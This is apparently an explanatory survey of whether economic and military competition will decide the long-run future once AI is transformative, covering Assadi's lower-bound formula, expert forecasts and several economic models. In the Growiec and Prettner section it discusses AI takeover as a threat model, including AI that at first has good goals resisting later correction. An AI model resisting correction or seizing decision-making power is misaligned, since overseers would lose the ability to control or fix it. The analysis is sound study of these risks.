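Pessimists answer that each successor may be a new design rather than a copy, so its makers would have to check that it shared their goals. A group that was happy with any powerful successor could skip the check. If checking slowed growth by a tenth of a percentage point a year, the group that skipped it would go from 1% to half of the total in about 4,600 years. The most powerful countries today are also not the ones that try hardest to control what their citizens believe. But this is weak evidence about AI, because governments can't copy their citizens or inspect their goals.

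The answer depends largely on how long technology keeps improving. If it eventually stops, AI systems can keep using a design they have already checked, and will need to do almost no further checking. Careless systems would have an advantage only while there were still better designs to find, but if that period lasted tens of thousands of years, they could have won by the end of it. Christiano conceded in the comments that values could change in important ways during the transition to machine intelligence, and put the chance that we would handle this at between 50% and 90%.

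Patient altruists could also wait forever for the competition to end. In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson (2021) argues that people who give less weight to reproduction than their rivals must accept that tendencies like theirs will make up a shrinking share of the future. Patient altruists avoid this only by behaving like everyone else until the competition ends. If it never ends, they never act differently, and a universe they run would look much the same as one run by Hanson's colonists. Bostrom similarly worried that some people would survive only by permanently suppressing their other inclinations.

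### Territory that rivals can't take

Competition could end without a world government or a treaty if defending territory took far fewer resources than attacking it. The more unequal the groups are, the larger this defensive advantage must be. If one group holds 1% of all resources and a hostile rival holds 99%, the small group is safe only if taking its territory requires at least 99 times the resources needed to defend it. Even then, it would have little left over for anything except defence, so it would need a still larger advantage to live as it liked.

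The sea gave the Andaman islanders this kind of protection from farmers until ships improved. Space might protect colonists more permanently. Assadi notes that in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies so far that nothing, not even a signal, can travel between them. Better ships would not change that unless our physics is wrong. After that, patient colonists could safely stop competing with other groups of galaxies.

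This would not protect anyone from rivals within the same group of galaxies, which gravity holds together. People there would still need a defensive advantage over much shorter distances, and nobody knows whether advanced weapons will favour attack or defence. Assadi adds that people would have to give up consumption now for benefits in the very distant future, and they may not be willing to.

Safety also doesn't guarantee much influence. A community that held on to one star system could live well for billions of years, but Bostrom would still call the outcome a disaster if rivals took all the others and used them for nothing worthwhile.

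### Would an unchosen future be a bad one?

Dafoe coined the term "value erosion" for the risk that competition will permanently and drastically reduce how good the future can be. The resulting future could still be better than nothing, but it would fall far short of what was possible.

Assadi takes this risk seriously because the things that spread most successfully need not be the most valuable. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes a view on which only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the value available. If that is right, a process that isn't aiming at this range will probably miss it. Natural selection can hit a narrow target when doing so helps animals survive, as it did when it produced flight more than once. We would need a reason to think that the best futures also help their inhabitants compete.

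But competition has already produced much that we value. Evolution gave us consciousness, love and curiosity without anyone choosing them. Tomasik points out that it also produced cooperation, because animals that return favours often do better than those that don't. Tomasik expects powerful agents to keep cooperating with each other, but is much less sure that anyone would care about the powerless.

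Even a world of endless work might not be miserable. In a passage reposted as *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), Bostrom warns against judging such a world by how we would feel in the workers' place, since they may have very different minds. The best worker might be one who loves the job. Assadi mentions this possibility, but also that competition might favour workers who are more afraid of failing. We can't tell from what we know about human motivation which kind would be more productive if the workers were software.

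People who agreed about all these facts could still disagree about which future is better. Suppose competition leads to 100 times as many people, each a tenth as well off as people would have been in a future that humanity chose. Someone who adds up everyone's welfare, as Christiano does, would consider the competitive future ten times better, while someone who cares about average welfare would consider it ten times worse. Both would prefer the chosen future if the workers in the competitive one were unconscious or suffering.

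Ending competition wouldn't guarantee a good result either. Assadi warns that a world government created to prevent value erosion could become a permanent tyranny. Tomasik would be more hopeful about a future without Darwinian competition, but notes that its rulers might run detailed simulations of wild nature and so recreate, on a far larger scale, the suffering that competition caused.

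## How do analyses that combine several disciplines weigh these forces?

Estimating how likely competition is to shape the long-run future takes economics, political science, military strategy and some physics. The 2025 debate on LessWrong was partly about which fields people rely on too much. The commenter compared economists who study transformative AI to someone with a hammer who sees only nails, and preferred approaches that don't "artificially inflate particular factors". The *Intelligence Curse* co-author made the same complaint about AI safety, saying that most discussion there drew on only machine learning and consequentialist moral philosophy (which judges actions by their results) and neglected economics, politics, institutional design and history. The co-author admitted that *The Intelligence Curse* itself said little about culture and propaganda.

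Both complaints can be right, because they are about different groups of writers. But adding disciplines doesn't settle how much weight each force deserves. That requires putting the forces into one calculation, or at least saying which would win when they conflict.

### Assadi's lower bound

Assadi offers the simplest calculation of this kind. Three things could stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination between rivals, or a defensive advantage so large that groups can ignore each other. If competition is bound to win when all three are absent, then

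P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

Suppose the three chances are 70%, 60% and 50%. The chance of an evolutionary future is then at least 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 21%. It could be higher, because a world government might exist and still let competition continue.

| No world government | No strong coordination | No strong defensive advantage | Lower bound |
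|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 50% | 21% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 73% |
| 5% | 60% | 50% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.8% |

Assadi doesn't recommend any numbers. The calculation shows that to dismiss an evolutionary future, a person must be very sure that one of the three safeguards will exist, or fairly sure that each of them will.

The inputs need different kinds of evidence. On world government, Assadi weighs the growth of the largest organised units, from single cells to ant colonies and from small human bands to superpowers, against the fact that no state has ever ruled the whole world. Asking whether an existing power will expand isn't enough, because a new one may emerge. In the year 600, someone wondering who might unite the Middle East and North Africa would have considered the Persian and Byzantine empires and missed the rise of Islam.

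New technology could help governments both keep agreements and cheat on them. Countries could deposit money that they would lose if they broke a treaty, or jointly build robots to enforce it. But a 2015 programming contest asked entrants to write nuclear warhead inspection software that secretly cheated while looking honest to expert readers. The winning program could pass off an object with very little nuclear material as a warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

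Wealth might make coordination easier. Suppose each doubling of wealth adds the same amount to a ruler's satisfaction, and a war would either double the ruler's wealth or reduce it to subsistence. A ruler with twice subsistence wealth gains from fighting if the chance of winning is above 50%, while one with 100 times subsistence wealth needs a chance above 87%. Assadi warns that this depends on human psychology, and that future decision-makers may not lose interest in extra wealth as they get richer, as people do.

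The safeguards may also fail together, which is why the formula uses conditional probabilities. Suppose future technology is equally likely to favour honesty or deception. If it favours honesty, the chance of no world government is 50% and the chance of no coordination is 30%. If it favours deception, both chances are 90%. The averages are still 70% and 60%, but the chance that both safeguards are absent is 48% instead of 42%, and the lower bound rises from 21% to 24%.

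### Does competition have to win?

The formula depends on the premise that competition must prevail if nothing on Assadi's list stops it. Assadi presents this as a view someone might hold, not as an established fact. If competition prevailed in only 60% of such cases, the 21% would fall to about 13%.

The premise could be false in several ways. Technology might change too fast for any practice to spread, at least for a while. Rivals might all run AI systems with the same goals, leaving no differences in values for selection to act on. Christiano's patient altruists might compete as hard as anyone and still keep their values. Competition could also lead to outcomes people like, for instance if free and educated citizens made states stronger.

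The lower bound could instead be too low, because the formula doesn't specify a time period. An agreement with a 0.1% chance of collapsing each year has about a 90% chance of lasting a century, but about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. If neither world governments nor agreements last that long, the first two inputs are close to 100% and the lower bound rises from 21% to about 50%. AI that could enforce an agreement indefinitely would lower the bound again.

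Assadi also says to lower the result to account for the chance that humanity goes extinct or uncontrolled AI seizes power first. If that chance is 20%, 21% becomes about 17%. But if firms gave AI control because they feared losing to rivals, competition caused the takeover, and this adjustment would understate competition's effect.

### Growth and extinction in one model

In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, the economist Jakub Growiec (2026) gives competitive pressure as the first reason to expect an AI takeover, because human decisions slow production and firms gain most when they automate all of it. Growiec describes four growth scenarios, which differ in what is technically possible but not in what governments allow. If full automation is impossible, growth either slows or continues at a steady pace. If it is possible, growth accelerates to the pace at which the economy accumulates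 computing power, or to an even faster pace on some new kind of hardware. In the last two scenarios, labour's share of income falls towards zero.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, add extinction. By a takeover they mean that AI makes the most important decisions and people can no longer interfere. They use four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives (p₁), that it takes over (p₂), that its goals conflict with human welfare (p₃), and that AI with good goals at first resists later correction (p₄). The chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment is

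p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄.

If all four probabilities are 50%, the total is about 19%. If competition raises the chance of a takeover from 50% to 90%, and the hurried safety work it causes raises the chance of bad goals from 50% to 70%, the total doubles to 38%.

Scenarios with similar chances of disaster can have very different chances of a good outcome. If all four probabilities are 50%, the chance of disaster is about 19%, and the chance of a takeover by AI that stays well-behaved is only 6%. If AI is certain to arrive, has an 80% chance of taking over, and has a 10% chance of each kind of failure, the chance of disaster is 15%, but the chance of a good takeover is 65%. Growiec and Prettner chose their probabilities to match public guesses by well-known people, so the numbers are illustrations, not evidence.

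In their main calculation, Growiec and Prettner estimate how much extinction risk a planner who cared about everyone would accept in exchange for faster growth. They assume 1.75% growth without a takeover and, in their main example, 30% with one. The answer depends heavily on θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. It also depends on how far people's consumption today exceeds the level at which life is worth no more than death. Their results imply that people consume about 47,000 times that level. The last column shows the same calculation with people consuming 100 times that level.

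| θ | Highest acceptable risk, Growiec and Prettner | Highest acceptable risk if the ratio is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 6% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 0.5% |

They prefer a θ of 1.5. At that value, someone 47,000 times above the threshold already has more than 99% of the satisfaction that any amount of consumption could provide, so further growth can add almost nothing. The 0.28% figure therefore depends heavily on this choice of θ, which few readers would notice. But even 6% is below many experts' estimates of the risk, so the case for caution still holds.

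In their model, Growiec and Prettner hold growth fixed within each scenario and assume there will be enough energy. They leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, which would cover most coups. They also give the planner no middle option in which AI speeds up growth under human control, although they say elsewhere that this could happen. If AI under human control raised growth to 5%, the acceptable risk of a takeover would fall from 0.28% to 0.17%.

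The largest omission from Growiec and Prettner's calculation is rivalry. A single planner can turn down a bad gamble, but a company or country that expects a rival to take it may not feel able to. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that a few leaders will probably make the decision, and that competition could push them to take the gamble. Because the calculation is about what humanity should accept, it offers little help in predicting what people will do.

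### A century of change in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse treat competition as one danger among many. They do model the speed of research, and estimate that the total thinking done by AI grows more than 500 times as fast as human research effort, which grows by less than 5% a year. Once AI does as much research as people do, they expect a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

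These analyses hold the speed of people and institutions roughly fixed. If all of history since 1925 had happened ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. But if only technology sped up tenfold, it would be as if people were awake for an hour and 40 minutes a day.

AI could speed up some political events more than others, which helps answer the LessWrong commenter's point that it would speed up politics as well as markets. A coup that depends on software and drones could come much sooner, while elections would still be held every four years. AI could therefore change the order of events, and we can see this without knowing exactly how fast it will improve.

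MacAskill and Moorhouse list competitive pressure as one of several challenges, along with AI takeover, new weapons, concentrated power and permanent values. They worry that countries willing to neglect safety would grow faster, and that careful countries would lower their standards to keep up. They also describe competition as a major source of past progress, and suggest that AI negotiators could help rivals reach deals.

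But they don't estimate the chance of each challenge or model how one affects another. They list a challenge if handling it changes the expected value of the future by at least 0.1% of the difference between immediate extinction and the best possible civilisation. A problem that barely qualified could therefore matter hundreds of times less than another on the same list. The list's breadth fits the commenter's wish that no single factor be inflated, but it doesn't show which factor is largest.

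### Economists who assume the AI exists

The US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) held a conference on transformative AI at Stanford in September 2025. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek explain in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* that they asked the contributors to assume that such AI exists and work out what follows. The sixteen chapters therefore contain little on whether or when it will arrive.

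Some chapters address how many rivals there would be. Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton find that high fixed costs and data advantages favour a few large AI providers. In a country that imports AI, workers could lose jobs while foreign monopolies keep much of the gain. Aaron Chatterji, Daniel Rock and Eduard Talamás argue that large corporations lose an advantage when any start-up can rent expert-level AI. Both could happen at once, with a few companies selling AI to thousands of competing customers.

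Competition might even favour an economy with less competition. Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig revisit the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planners can't collect all the local knowledge that markets use. AI might be able to collect and process that knowledge, which could make central planning more efficient than markets. As with Dai's argument about giant AI-run firms, the economic question would then become a political one about who controls the planner.

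Pascual Restrepo's chapter models long-run labour markets. In the model, wages approach the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labour's share of income approaches zero even if people keep some jobs. As in Growiec's scenarios, this result follows from what AI can do, and no law or revolt intervenes to change it.

None of the sixteen chapters is mainly about coups, war or treaties, so the commenter's complaint about economists fits this volume fairly well. Agrawal and colleagues do include decision-making power and relations between states in a separate list of nine research topics. NBER rules also bar the contributors from recommending policies.

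The volume does cover extinction. Charles Jones estimates that society should spend more than 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI, and about 16% in the baseline case. Growiec and Prettner find that, when θ is 1, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. These estimates don't necessarily conflict, because 87.5% is the most that people would give up for complete safety, while Jones estimates how much is worth spending to reduce the risk.

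### What experts expect

Surveys could supply some of the numbers these models need. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 forecasters with unusually accurate records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists gave a 14% chance to a rapid scenario, in which AI could run a business as well as a competent chief executive by 2030.

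The economists' median growth forecasts were modest even for the rapid scenario, but the medians leave out a lot of uncertainty. The table shows their forecasts for that scenario next to estimates of how likely AI is to cause extinction or a permanent loss of control.

| Question | Estimates |
|---|---|
| US growth in 2050, rapid scenario | median 3.5%, 80% range 1.0–7.0% |
| US labour-force participation in 2050, rapid scenario | median 55%, 80% range 45.5–61% |
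| Extinction from AI, record-holding forecasters | 0.38% |
| Extinction or near-extinction from AI by 2100, users of the forecasting site Metaculus | about 3% |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment because people can't control AI, AI researchers | just over half gave 10% or more |

The last three rows come from different surveys that worded their questions differently, which may explain part of the spread. Individual guesses vary even more. Growiec and Prettner quote estimates of below 0.01% from the AI researcher Yann LeCun and above 95% from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

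Outside the survey, growth estimates also vary. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* cites one projection that AI will raise US output by a total of 1.5% by 2035, and an OECD estimate that it could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* quotes a Goldman Sachs forecast that widespread adoption would raise world output by 7% over ten years.

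Labour's share of income can fall even if labour-force participation doesn't, because people can keep their jobs while wages fall behind profits. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) cites an estimate that AI may have lowered labour's share by 0.09 to 0.31 percentage points, from 52%. That is tiny compared with the fall to zero in Restrepo's and Growiec's models, but the estimate covers AI that still needs people for most work, so it can't be used to predict what would happen once AI no longer needed them.

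Forecasts of when that will happen have been unstable. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI researchers' median date for AI that can do every human task was 2047, 13 years sooner than in a survey a year earlier. Their median date for the automation of all jobs was 2116, 48 years sooner than in the earlier survey. Prediction markets and models based on computing power put human-level AI in the 2030s.

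Better forecasts of AI's abilities might not resolve much of the disagreement about long-run economic outcomes. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, experts disagreed about these outcomes mainly because they expected different economic effects from highly capable AI, and much less because they expected different rates of AI progress. This supports the co-author's complaint that AI safety has relied too heavily on machine learning. It gives less support to the idea that economists already know the answer, since they also disagreed among themselves.

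The surveys also provide no estimate of the growth gap between rivals, the number that matters most for selection, because they cover only growth in the whole economy. Sytsma's RAND model tracks the gap between two blocs, but its inputs are guesses. The surveys' headline questions also don't cover the chance of a world government, lasting coordination or defensive advantage, so anyone using Assadi's formula has to guess those too.

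### Time, growth gaps and the number of rivals

Much of the disagreement arises because writers have different situations in mind. Some consider a coup that might take days, while Assadi's argument covers the whole future. The number of rivals also matters, because an agreement usually needs all of them to comply. If each rival independently has a 95% chance of keeping an agreement for ten years, the chance that all of them keep it is about 90% with two rivals, 60% with ten and 8% with fifty.

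The table combines this with the growth-gap formula to show how far a group that starts with 1% of the total would get if nobody copied or stopped it. The last column is a judgement.

| Time horizon | Growth gap, percentage points a year | Rivals | Share reached | What probably matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1 | many | 1.1% | politics |
| 10 years | 30 | many | 17% | politics, under growing economic pressure |
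| 30 years | 30 | many | 99% | competition, unless governments stop it |
| 100 years | 1 | two or three | 2.7% | politics, including treaties |
| 10,000 years | 0.1 | many | 99.6% | competition |
| any | any | one | – | the dominant power's choices |

Copying could make competition matter earlier than the table suggests. A large gap can also change the number of rivals. If the fast-growing 1% is thousands of firms, they may keep competing with each other after everyone else has gone, but if it is a single country, it could become a dominant power.
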